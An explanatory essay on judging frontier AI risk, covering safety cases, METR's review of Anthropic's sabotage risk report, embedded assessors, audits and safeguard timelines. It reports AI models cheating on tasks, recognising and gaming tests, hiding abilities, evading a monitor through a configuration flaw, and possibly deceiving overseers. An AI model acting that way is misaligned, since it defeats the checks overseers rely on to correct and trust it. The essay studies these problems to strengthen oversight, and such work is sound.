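Suppose there is an 8% chance that a model has a dangerous skill. If releasing a model with the skill brings a 10% yearly chance of a severe attack, and releasing one without it brings a 0.1% chance, the overall risk is about 0.9% a year. A developer with a tolerance of 1% a year could release the model. It could also use that tolerance to set a threshold, releasing the model only if the chance that it has the skill is below about 9%.

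Now suppose some models hide the skill, so the test detects it only 30% of the time. After the same clean result, the chance that the model has the skill is about 16% and the yearly risk is about 1.7%, well over the tolerance. The decision depends on how well the test works, which is especially hard to know for models that recognise tests.

Jackson and colleagues drew on a workshop with 22 experts to list open questions in risk modelling. The questions cover most of the method: how to structure a risk model, what it should include, how to combine different kinds of evidence, how to check the result and who should oversee the process.

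Checking the result is especially hard for rare events. In the hacking example, the developer expected one attack every 50 years, but the true rate would be one every five years if there were ten times as many criminal groups as it assumed. The chance of no attack in the first year is about 98% at the lower rate and 82% at the higher one, so a year without an attack would barely help distinguish between the two rates.

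Even a poor estimate can make a disagreement more specific, because a critic can say which number is wrong and see how much it matters. Jackson and colleagues call for independent evaluation alongside such models, institutions that can keep the models up to date, and tiered disclosure, which would let developers share sensitive details with fewer people than other information.

### Arguing that a system is safe

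In a safety case, the developer starts with the claim that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use, breaks that claim into smaller ones and supports each with evidence. A quantitative estimate can be part of that evidence, so a regulator could ask for both a safety case and an estimate.

Stelling and colleagues describe three arguments that developers typically use: that the model lacks the dangerous skill (inability), that safeguards would prevent harm even if the model had the skill (control), and that the model is unlikely to attempt anything harmful (alignment).

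Inability arguments are often the simplest to make, but they stop working as models improve, as Anthropic found in biology. Alignment arguments do little to address misuse by people, and they need evidence about what a model is inclined to do, which is still weak. As models become more capable, developers will probably have to rely more on control arguments, and therefore on proof that their safeguards work.

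The structure of a safety case affects how much confidence it deserves. If the conclusion needs four separate claims to be true, and each has an independent 95% chance of being true, the chance that all four are true is about 81%. A case is stronger when either of two claims would be enough to support the conclusion, but both claims can fail for the same reason. A model that hid its skills from testers might also be able to hide its actions from monitors, in which case the inability argument and the control argument would both fail.

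Safety cases don't give a common score, so a regulator can't easily use them to rank developers. The company that wants to release a model usually writes the safety case itself, and may leave out risks it hasn't thought of. Outside reviewers can look for these gaps. In July 2026, Barrett and colleagues published lessons from an external review of a safety case in which Google DeepMind argued that a model was unable to scheme, or secretly pursue goals of its own.

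### Who chooses the tolerance?

All these methods require someone to decide how much risk is acceptable. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission made this decision for nuclear power in 1986, when it set a goal that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to nearby residents' risk of sudden accidental death. Engineers can estimate whether a reactor meets this goal, but the commission could not have determined by measurement whether the limit should be 0.1%, 1% or 0.01%.

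Legislators working on AI have specified how bad an outcome must be more precisely than how likely it may be. The July text of *The Frontier Act* (2026), a US bill that its sponsor has since revised, defines a catastrophic risk by the same casualty and damage figures as California's law. The risk must be "foreseeable and material", but the definition gives no probability. Two developers could accept this definition and still disagree about whether the tolerable yearly chance of such an incident is one in 100 or one in 10,000.

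One argument for letting developers choose their own limits is that they know their models best and can change a limit faster than a legislature can. The European Code of Practice largely takes this approach. But a developer earns the revenue from a release, and most of the people a catastrophe would harm have no say in the decision.

The risks that separate companies accept also add up. If ten developers each accept an independent 1% yearly chance of causing a catastrophe, the combined yearly chance is about 9.6%, though each company could truthfully call its own share small. Only a body with authority over all the developers can set a limit on the total, and a national government has that authority only over the developers it controls.

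Britain's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee puts defining harms and acceptable risks first in its list of gaps. In the United States, the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined Consumer Reports and others in a September letter asking the Senate to let "the government, not AI companies" set binding safety standards. FAR.AI and the Future of Life Institute also signed, so two of the groups that test or grade developers have taken a side on who should make the rules.

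By early December, Hashim and colleagues counted three serious bills in Congress that would let the government block dangerous models. One of them, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model. An official who approves a model under such a law accepts some level of risk on the public's behalf, even if no law or regulation states that level. If Congress or a regulator published it, people could at least see it and object.

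## Who could certify that a developer is ready?

As of late 2026, nobody certifies that a frontier developer's safeguards are adequate. Outsiders do several narrower jobs, all of which people often call "audits" even though they support very different conclusions.

### Testing, reviewing, auditing and certifying

The most common kind of outside check is testing, which means giving a model tasks or attacks and recording what it does. In the GovAI paper *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) point out that testers have mostly reached models through an online connection, so they see the model but not the monitoring, permissions and people around it.

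An outsider can also review a company's argument that its risks are low. METR has done this for Anthropic since a pilot that covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 (METR, 2025).

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit as verifying a developer's safety and security claims, and judging its systems and practices against relevant standards, with deep access to non-public information. So far, such audits have mainly been short pilots. Illinois requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, but the auditor checks compliance with a law under which each developer writes its own safety framework. Anthropic and other companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

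Certification is a formal statement that a company or product meets a published standard. Anthropic is certified under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI. A company can meet this standard by running its management processes properly, but the standard doesn't limit how often a filter for biological questions may fail. Certifying readiness would require a scale that matches protections to dangers, and governments and developers haven't agreed on one.

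### METR's review of the case for Claude Opus 4.6

In its *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic argued that the model was very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe by acting on its own against its developer's wishes. The company considered eight ways this could happen, such as the model poisoning its successors' training data. It also made four general claims: that the model's training was unlikely to produce dangerous goals, that Anthropic's tests had found none, that the model couldn't have hidden such goals from those tests, and that the model wasn't capable enough to carry out long, secret plans under monitoring.

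METR began reviewing Anthropic's sabotage risk report on 11 February 2026. According to its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR saw the full report, including five passages that Anthropic withheld from the public, as well as a draft of an internal Anthropic critique. Anthropic also answered more than two dozen questions.

METR agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible". But it said it would have been less confident if the public hadn't already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. A reviewer who has to decide before release wouldn't have that evidence.

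METR had two major objections. It thought the model might have recognised Anthropic's artificial test scenarios, and it knew of misbehaviour that made it doubt the tests would catch everything. Opus 4.6, for instance, cheated in 19 runs of METR's own tasks and the previous model in five, though the conditions weren't identical. METR therefore remained uncertain whether the model could have dangerous hidden goals.

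The other objection was that Anthropic had little evidence about the upper limit of the model's abilities. It relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, and reported that none of them believed the model could be made into a substitute for an entry-level researcher within three months. Five had first answered that this was likely or already possible, but changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them. METR worried that the follow-up had pressured them.

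Anthropic received METR's draft on 25 February and sent back a revised report on 3 March. In the updated *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR dropped two significant objections and six minor ones, and changed its view of the claim about training from "mostly agree" to "agree". Both major objections remained. Anthropic could address many of the smaller points by rewriting its argument, but addressing the major ones required new experiments.

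Private access also revealed problems that readers of the public report couldn't have seen. Anthropic told METR that an experiment testing whether the model could complete suspicious side tasks unnoticed had methodological flaws and had probably overstated the model's ability. This made METR slightly less worried about that result but slightly more worried that other experiments had undetected flaws.

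Anthropic could have vetoed publication but didn't, though METR reworded one minor point to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained the model. Anthropic had already released the model, and the decision would have remained with Anthropic even if the verdict had been unfavorable.

### Assessors inside companies

METR said in March that it wanted to limit Anthropic's control over publication to redactions. Anthropic agreed to this for the METR team it gave employee-like access in October. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reported that the team's six evaluators could publish their conclusions without a veto. Anthropic can still require them to remove certain sensitive findings (*Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, EconoTimes, 2026).

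Charnock and colleagues want every frontier developer to host such "embedded" assessors permanently. The assessors would see the same systems, records and staff as the company's own risk researchers, and the company would have to explain any refusal. They would publish a detailed report at least every three months. The company could remove sensitive information, but couldn't remove a finding just because it made the company look bad.

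The pilots suggest that this access could help reveal flaws that are hard to spot from outside. A METR researcher who tested Anthropic's internal monitoring in March found that changing a single setting could make an agent's activity appear to come from somewhere else, so the monitor ignored it. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone who didn't know Anthropic's infrastructure. Anthropic fixed another gap in its monitoring within 24 hours of learning about it.

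Assessors inside a company can also study a model while it is still in training. Charnock and colleagues cite a study of OpenAI's o3 in which the model's written reasoning mentioned being evaluated 2% of the time early in one stage of training and more than 20% of the time later. A tester who received only the finished model wouldn't know about the increase, or which training tasks might have caused it.

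OpenAI has started more cautiously. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months looking for signs that models try to subvert human control. Their access has set limits, but OpenAI agreed that they could explain those limits publicly. Transluce has six weeks to examine OpenAI's own alignment tests, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

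Sam Altman had promised employee-level access in September, but researchers told NPR that the programme fell far short of that (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agreed that OpenAI hadn't met the pledge, but praised its choice of assessors and noted that it had invited them voluntarily.

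### Graded audits

Brundage and colleagues, led by a researcher at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), propose four AI Assurance Levels. The levels show how much an auditor has been able to check, and therefore how much confidence the auditor's conclusion deserves, rather than how safe a company is.

At the lowest level, AAL-1, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and mostly examines a particular system. This matches the best current practice, and METR's review of Opus 4.6 was probably at this level. An AAL-2 auditor has more private information, takes less on trust and examines the company as a whole, including models it uses only internally. Brundage and colleagues want the leading developers to reach AAL-2 soon, but say that AAL-3 and AAL-4 aren't yet feasible. At AAL-4, an auditor could rule out any significant deception by the company.

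They also want an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the American body that oversees accounting firms. It would set standards, subject to government approval, and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Some of the pressure to pass an audit would come from customers and insurers. Governments, for example, could refuse to buy from developers that hadn't been audited.

### Compulsory government tests

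In December, Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) called for laws requiring governments to test the most advanced models before release. Qualified private assessors would add to this testing but wouldn't replace it. Governments could respond to a bad result by first demanding more information, tests or safeguards, and later, if necessary, restricting the developer's access to computing power.

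Microsoft builds AI models and competes with other developers, so it has a commercial interest in where governments set the limits. Its proposal would still fill a gap in the other two by giving a government the legal power to stop a release.

| | Assessors inside companies | Graded audits | Government tests before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | Open, but payment can't depend on the findings | Usually the company, though the proposal calls for alternatives | Governments invest in testing bodies |
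| Who appoints the assessor? | The developer and assessor agree terms | The company chooses, under rules against shopping for a lenient auditor | The law gives the job to government |
| What access? | The same as the company's own risk researchers | More at each level | Direct testing of the model in secure facilities |
| What happens on failure? | The assessor goes to a senior manager, then the board, and later perhaps to government | The board and sometimes regulators see the full report | Extra conditions, then restrictions |

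A test tied to release would have missed the unreleased OpenAI model that attacked Hugging Face. Assessors inside the company might have noticed the gap in monitoring, but they couldn't have ordered OpenAI to stop. The two proposals would work better together, with assessors who watch a company all year and a government that can act on what they find.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation regulators can act on what they find, but with the Boeing 737 MAX this power was of little use because they didn't know enough about the aircraft. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets manufacturers' employees do some certification work on its behalf, partly because it lacks the staff and specialist knowledge to do it all itself. Boeing employees therefore checked much of the new aircraft.

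The Boeing 737 MAX had software that could push its nose down based on a single sensor. Boeing made this software much more powerful during development, and key FAA officials didn't know. Faulty sensor readings triggered it on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people. A congressional investigation concluded in 2020 that the FAA had delegated too much to Boeing and that Boeing employees who worked on the FAA's behalf had conflicts of interest. In a 2021 settlement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the software.

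An AI company could mislead an assessor in the same way, or forget to mention a change. METR's reviewers of Opus 4.6 relied largely on Anthropic for non-public information, and Anthropic volunteered the flaws in its experiment, which a less candid company might have kept quiet about. Access to live systems and a legal duty to report changes would each make this harder.

Certifying AI developers is in one respect harder than the comparison with the FAA suggests, because AI assessors are still developing their methods, whereas the FAA had decades of standards and accident investigations to work from.

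### Dependence on the companies

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff, Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants METR, and the two organisations are too close. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges thinks the independence rules for accountants, if applied to METR, would probably force it to withdraw.

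Charnock and colleagues think that excluding everyone with ties to the industry would be impractical because so few people have the necessary skills. They would instead manage such ties through disclosure, rotation and waiting periods before assessors could join a company they had assessed. Some senior American bank examiners, for example, must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they have supervised.

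These rules could make assessors less tempted to be lenient, but they wouldn't resolve the concern about authority, because a company that can end an assessment whenever it likes has an advantage over even the most honest assessor. That is a good argument for legally requiring companies to give assessors access. It is a weaker argument for doing without METR until then, since METR's reviews have already exposed flaws that Anthropic had missed.

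Government testers don't depend on developers for money but may depend on them for access. They can also be less open than private assessors. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that prominent groups on the left and right asked the Trump administration to publish an AI security framework it had kept secret.

### Too few experts, too many secrets

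If each of the 12 or so companies with safety frameworks hosted a team of six assessors, as Anthropic does, they would need about 72 at any one time, and more to allow for rotation. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluation groups might have to take people off pre-release model testing, but expect demand to attract more people eventually. Until then, it would make sense to send assessors first to the few developers with the most capable models.

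Companies also worry about leaks. An assessor may overhear plans that have nothing to do with safety, and a court may later demand the assessor's records. For example, a US court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on how hackers had broken in.

But working on site can be safer than testing from outside, which often means sending passwords or other credentials over the internet. A company can require assessors to use its computers, record what they open and check what they take away. Charnock and colleagues add that an assessor bound by a waiting period may pose less of a risk than an employee who can leave for a competitor straight away.

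### When a certificate should expire

Brundage and colleagues write that an accurate conclusion can become misleading "within days or weeks" because companies keep changing their models and the software around them. They want each finding to state the conditions it depends on and to expire automatically when any of those conditions is no longer met.

METR's review shows what such a condition might look like. Anthropic wanted its conclusion about Opus 4.6 to cover similar future models. METR mostly agreed, but thought the argument should apply only while no other major AI developer uses a Claude model at scale, because another developer might have weaker safeguards against sabotage. If one did, the conclusion would need another look even though the model hadn't changed.

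Automatic expiry could be hard to apply. If a developer adjusts its filters every day, a strict rule would cancel its certificate every day, while a loose rule would let harmful changes through. Permanent assessors could decide which changes matter, but certification would again depend on their judgement and independence.

### False reassurance

A weak certificate may be worse than none if it leads people to relax. Charnock and colleagues say this about the most minimal disclosure, a statement that a review took place, because readers may take it to mean the company passed.

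In a conversation published by Lawfare, Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discussed the "Volkswagen problem", named after the carmaker whose software detected emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. An AI model that recognises tests could similarly behave better during them than in normal use, without anyone at the company intending it.

Detailed reports and assurance levels would help careful readers see what an assessor had and hadn't checked, but they would do less for people who see only a headline. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) similarly warns that assessments may achieve little if companies give the findings little weight in their decisions. According to Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026), OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This is sensible for a flaw that attackers could use,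 but during the delay the public may trust a safeguard that assessors know is broken.

### Recognising another country's certificate

Suppose a British body has assessed a model and Japan wants to rely on the result. Japan would need to know that the tests covered the dangers it cares about, that the testers were competent, and that the model sold in Japan was the one they had tested. Microsoft proposes that governments agree on test specifications, standards of evidence and qualifications for evaluators, and hold joint testing exercises. Governments would then recognise each other's assessments where the requirements and methods were equivalent.

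Japan could check that it had the right model without seeing the weights. The British testers would compute a cryptographic hash, a short code derived from the weights. Changing even one number in the weights would change the code, and nobody could practically recover the weights from the code. If the weights of the model running in Japan gave the same code, the two files would be the same.

A dishonest company could defeat this check by reporting the old code while running a new model, so an inspector or a tamper-resistant chip would have to calculate the code. The code also covers only the weights, so testers would need separate codes for the filters and settings around them.

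Foreign inspectors could check other claims on the developer's own machines. Charnock and colleagues point to patent disputes, in which experts read a company's source code on secured computers but can't take copies away, and to international nuclear inspectors, who visit only agreed points within a site. Such arrangements might be enough among allies, but the United States and China would probably want something closer to AAL-4, which doesn't exist yet.

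Recognizing another country's certificate would save work, but it would remove a second check that might catch a problem the first had missed. Aviation authorities learned this from the 737 MAX. Many countries had relied heavily on the American certificate. After the second crash, China and the European Union grounded the plane before the United States did, and European officials carried out their own review before letting it fly again.

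The national AI institutes don't issue certificates, so they are still a long way from recognising one another's. Several governments, including the United States, Britain, Japan and Singapore, formed a network of institutes in November 2024, and members have run joint tests. The British and American institutes also published a joint assessment of Kimi K3. Scientific contact extends further. Participants from Chinese universities and Huawei joined Japanese and Singaporean researchers in the work behind the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus* (2026).

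Official requirements in the United States and China still differ widely. *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China’s Model To Washington* compares the American tests with China's 2023 rules, which require security assessments for generative AI services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. Officials in either country would learn little of what they want to know from the other country's approval.

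Allied governments may not get to test the same models. Semafor reported in September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to Britain's AI Security Institute, which raised fears in Britain that only the US government would get to review frontier AI. Britain could accept an American assessment instead, but it would not have tested the model itself.

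## Can anyone know in advance that safeguards will be ready in time?

Even the best certificate covers only safeguards that already exist. A claim that safeguards will be adequate by the time dangerous models arrive is a prediction. Whether it proves correct depends on when the dangerous abilities appear, when developers finish the safeguards against them, and whether safeguards that worked on weaker models still work on stronger ones.

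### How fast are models improving?

The simplest way to forecast capability is to extend a trend, but the trends keep changing. *METR Time Horizons* reports that METR has halved its estimate of how quickly the length of tasks AI agents can complete doubles, from every seven months to about every three and a half for newer models. In the nine months it takes to build the safeguard in the earlier example, the tasks would become 5.9 times as long at the new rate, compared with 2.4 times at the old one.

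A sharper change became public in November 2026, when OpenAI published its record of pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, taken before the later training that turns it into an assistant. OpenAI tested 13 models on a sample of its own code. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated for METR that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and then by 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual, the probability that its models typically give to the correct next piece of text is now rising by about 17% a year, compared with 2% before.

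Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up around the arrival of reasoning models, but one of its four measures, based on a test called WeirdML V2, showed no change of pace. Epoch AI suggests this may be because the test gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and recent training hasn't focused on those conditions.

These findings can all be true, because they concern different measures and periods. But anyone planning safeguards for the whole industry has to choose a rate, and the published figures range from steady progress to a sevenfold acceleration.

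The cause of the steep fall matters as much as its rate, because it affects whether the fall will continue. A LessWrong commenter suggests in *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed the problem, and then applied two years of research at once. If so, the fall is a one-off catch-up and should level off, but if AI is speeding up its own development, the fall could get steeper. Another commenter points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that on a general capability index, OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. On that account, each company sped up once, at a different time, so nobody should expect a smooth curve for the industry.

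Even a perfect forecast of loss wouldn't be enough to predict when a particular danger will arrive. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's complaint that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. A team building a filter for biological weapons needs that prediction to know when the filter must be ready.

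People also disagree about what models can do now. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasters' estimates of how long a task models can complete 80% of the time with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. The forecasters' estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Naam concludes that influential forecasts exaggerate what models can do. That is reassuring about messy research work, but less so about hacking, because an agent can often check for itself whether an attack has worked, as it can in the tests on which models do best.

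### What an acceleration does to a safeguard schedule

Suppose a dangerous ability is 12 months away at the current pace, and a safeguard started today takes nine months to build, leaving three months to spare. If progress doubles in speed after three months, the remaining nine months of progress take four and a half, so the ability arrives after seven and a half months, six weeks before the safeguard. If progress instead became seven times as fast, the safeguard would be almost five months late. That is an extreme case, since a sevenfold change in loss needn't mean a sevenfold change in danger.

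Suppose a safeguard takes nine months to build and the dangerous ability it guards against is expected in 12. If AI progress halved in speed after three months, the safeguard would be ready a year early, but that spare year would not protect anyone from a different danger that had arrived too soon. A forecast can therefore be right on average and still leave people exposed. If the ability is equally likely to arrive after six months or 18, the average is still 12 months, but half the time the safeguard is three months late, so the expected exposure is a month and a half.

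People also notice an acceleration late, because they need to see several new models to tell a new trend from one unusually good release. Cotra and Denain date the change in OpenAI's loss to February 2026, and the public learned of it in November. OpenAI must have known earlier, but a regulator or rival that waited for the published figures would have lost nine months, which is as long as the safeguard in the example takes to build.

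### Can AI speed up safety research too?

The main hope for having safeguards ready in time is that whatever speeds up capability research will also speed up safety research. In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, frmsaul (2026) calls this the AI companies' main strategy for alignment, which means making models act as their developers intend.

The best evidence for it comes from an Anthropic experiment described in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). AI agents worked on ten known faults in small open models, including deception, flattery of users and weakness to jailbreaks. Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, spent about 30 minutes training the model with it and saw the score. It then shared the result so the other four could build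 on it.

The researchers designed the score to prevent narrow fixes. For each test, they measured how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect result the new method had closed. They took the geometric mean of these results, which is low if any test goes badly. A method that closed 90% of the gap on one test and 10% on another would score 30%, while a simple average would give 50%. They also rejected methods that damaged the model's general abilities.

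The agents reduced all ten faults, and the gains carried over to tests the agents had never seen. The researchers collected ideas for fixing seven of the faults from 28 people who averaged two and a half years in AI safety. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour, while the people received $150.

The contest was unequal. Each person had up to eight hours to write an idea and could not see its results and improve it, whereas the agents' winning method was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues therefore see the result as evidence for dividing the work, with people choosing what to measure and agents searching for methods. They also caught agents cheating in 2.4% of attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model to get a higher score by chance.

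Even so, the experiment shows that agents can do in days what would take a human team much longer, if someone has already written a good test. Anthropic's automated system for finding jailbreaks in its biological weapons filters took 24 to 48 hours to match or beat what outsiders had found over weeks or months. A developer that can find weaknesses that quickly should be able to shorten the nine months in the example.

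### Safety research without a score

Many important safety questions have no such test. For example, Chen and colleagues write that a failure may be new, or may have been too minor in weaker models for anyone to have written a test for it. They add that harder failures may appear only when agents work for days, which would make experiments long and expensive. They also write that alignment "may improve more slowly than capability" because feedback on capability is easier to get.

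Somebody then has to judge which research is worth doing, and models have been poor at this. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two safety research proposals was better, and compared their choices with those of experienced researchers on 92 pairs. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the experts 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and another human researcher would agree an estimated 77% of the time. With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten points either way, so even the best model may have done little better than guessing.

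Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance at judging safety research, although both were among the leaders on general tests of AI agents. This skill therefore doesn't seem to improve automatically with models' other abilities.

The human scores also give reason for caution, because the researchers agreed on only 53% of comparisons before they discussed their disagreements. The 77% figure is for pairs where they had talked, felt strongly and given the two proposals clearly different marks. If experts often can't agree on which proposal is better, nobody can say with much confidence when the research will produce a working safeguard.

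*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well models design experiments in AI development by comparing how much computing power a model and a human expert need to reach the same result. A model that needs half as much as the expert gets a multiplier of two. Since December 2025 this multiplier has doubled about every three months, compared with every 14 months before. The tasks all involve experiments that return a number.

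Results from other tests are less impressive. Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, had models write proposals from the literature available in 2025 and compared them with what researchers published in 2026. The models fell well short of the human research communities. Owen (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, concludes that it cannot, based on early evidence from a test by Epoch AI. So AI may not yet be taking over capability research either. But if AI takes over research in the order these results suggest, work that can be clearly scored will speed up first. That favours jailbreak filters over ways of finding hidden goals, and capability research over much of safety research.

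### Will today's safeguards work on stronger models?

A safeguard can be finished on time and still fail if the model it has to control is stronger than those its developers tested it on. Chen and colleagues found that their agents' methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. This is encouraging, but a larger model of the same kind may have no new way to defeat the safeguard. The researchers also didn't check whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, the kind that produced much of the difference between GPT-4o and o3.

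In a second experiment, the researchers asked a slightly weaker model to improve a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5, which scores 156 on Epoch AI's capability index, wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 158. After about 60 hours, the stronger model scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. Developers wouldn't need to predict much if each generation could make the next one safe in this way, but this test covered only a two-point gap and the ten faults that the researchers already knew how to measure.

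The record of past models is little evidence that safeguards will work on a model with new abilities. Companies have released many models and none has caused a catastrophe, but safeguards can't have prevented harms that no model was able to cause.

Suppose a developer's monitoring either works well or works only because current models are bad at hiding from it, and both seem equally likely. The chance of getting through a year without a disaster is 99% with good monitoring and 98% with the other kind, because today's models couldn't cause one anyway. After a year without a disaster, the probability that the monitoring is good rises from 50% to 0.99/(0.99 + 0.98), or 50.3%. Ten such years would raise it only to about 53%, even if the models never changed.

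The record is more useful for judging safeguards against misuse than safeguards against loss of control. People attack misuse filters every day, so a weak filter soon fails visibly, and the developer can repair it. With loss of control, the ability that creates the danger can also disable the safeguard. Companies now rely on reading a model's reasoning, on monitors that are sometimes weaker than the model they watch, and on tests that the model might recognise. These methods work best on a model that can't deceive its overseers. A model that can would be their first real test, and if they failed, the developer might still see no failures.

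Optimists reply that abilities arrive gradually, so the first failures should be small enough to learn from. The break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents in 2026 support this, since both companies improved their monitoring afterwards and nobody died. But developers can learn this way only if they notice the early failures and have enough time before the serious ones. A sudden acceleration would leave them less time, and a model that is good at hiding would keep them from noticing the early failures.

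Developers could test whether safeguards transfer by trying those built for one generation of models, unchanged, on the next. Chen and colleagues suggest a similar test for failures, which involves training a forecaster to predict a new generation's faults using only information about earlier ones, then checking its predictions. Repeating the safeguard test over several generations would show how often old safeguards work on new models, but the results might not predict when a generation will learn to get round them.

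### Anthropic's record on dated goals

The claim that safeguards will be ready in time is easier to test when a developer names a safeguard and a date. Anthropic does this in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, and its *Previous goals* (2026) lists the goals that are no longer on the roadmap.

| Goal | Original target | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Start ambitious security projects | 1 April 2026 | Done by 2 April |
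| Report on how long to keep customers' data for safety checks | 1 April 2026 | Finished on 29 March |
| Study the cost of working under extreme security | 15 May 2026 | Moved to 30 September, then "broadly achieved" |
| Publish policy proposals for governments | 1 July 2026 | Counted as met on 8 July |
| Build a way to verify which model weights produced an answer | 30 September 2026 | Prototype built |
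| Check systematically that training and behaviour match Claude's published principles | 1 October 2026 | Partly done, then retired on 19 October |
| Find jailbreaks at least as well as outsiders do | 1 January 2027 | Finished on 6 October 2026 |

Anthropic says it achieved six of the seven goals, one of them after moving the date by four and a half months. That is a good record for a list that includes real research problems, but some goals were easy, such as writing an internal report, and Anthropic judged its own success. The roadmap also lists "public goals" rather than commitments, and Mowshowitz criticises this distinction in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

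Anthropic retired its alignment goal, the one that bears most directly on loss of control. The company had done much of the work, but it had tested its own arguments about alignment less extensively than it intended. It had also stopped routinely running one check on a sample of its training data because the check found nothing that existing reviews had missed. Anthropic says it is still considering which alignment goals would be most effective, and its roadmap had no dated alignment goal after 19 October.

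The jailbreak goal is a better model for future milestones because readers can see what success meant. Anthropic compared its system with human participants on eight questions and three generations of filters, and the system won 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied the other. But the goal was about finding weaknesses, and a company can get better at that without its filters becoming strong enough.

The remaining dates are also tight. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) calls it plausible that, as soon as early 2027, the company's systems could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams. Anthropic expects to have met most of its goals by then. Two of them, comprehensive records of its internal AI development and automated investigation of attacks, are due on 1 January 2027. Its broadest security goal is due on 1 July, which could be several months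 after the capability arrives, and Anthropic aims to complete only "a strong majority" of the listed improvements by that date.

Anthropic attaches phrases such as "moderate confidence" to some goals, but percentages would be more useful. If a developer gave itself a 70% chance of meeting each of 50 goals, readers could check whether it met about 35 of them and judge how far to trust its next estimate. To judge Anthropic's estimates this way, readers would need Anthropic's own record, and seven goals are too few for that.

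### Letting AI forecast the risk

In September 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), which publishes weekly forecasts of catastrophe made by AI models. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) explains that four leading models each search the web and estimate the probability of various disasters, and the institute reports the median. On 10 September, the models gave a 0.47% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing at least a tenth of humanity by the end of 2030, and 6% by 2050. Human experts, asked a similar question a few months earlier, gave 2% by 2050.

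In AIRO, the models forecast that the best score on Epoch AI's index would reach 176 by March 2027, 18 points above the early Opus 4.8 that Sonnet 5 helped to align. Their estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose, typically by a factor of 1.42, when they assumed faster progress than they had forecast. Applied to the headline estimate of 0.47%, that factor gives about 0.67%. The increase suggests that the estimates did not assume safeguards would speed up along with capability, because if they had, faster progress should have made little difference.

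The institute trusts such forecasts partly because in July 2026 a model matched the best human forecasters on its general forecasting test. But that test uses questions whose answers soon become known. AIRO's main questions are about events that have never happened, so its answers, like other estimates of rare disasters, may never be checkable.

The four models' forecasts for 2050 ranged widely, from 1.5% to 7.5%. At launch, all four models came from OpenAI and Anthropic, so they may share blind spots. They were also partly forecasting how safely their own makers will behave. Because they rely on published sources, their forecasts can't account for an unreported incident or an unreleased model.

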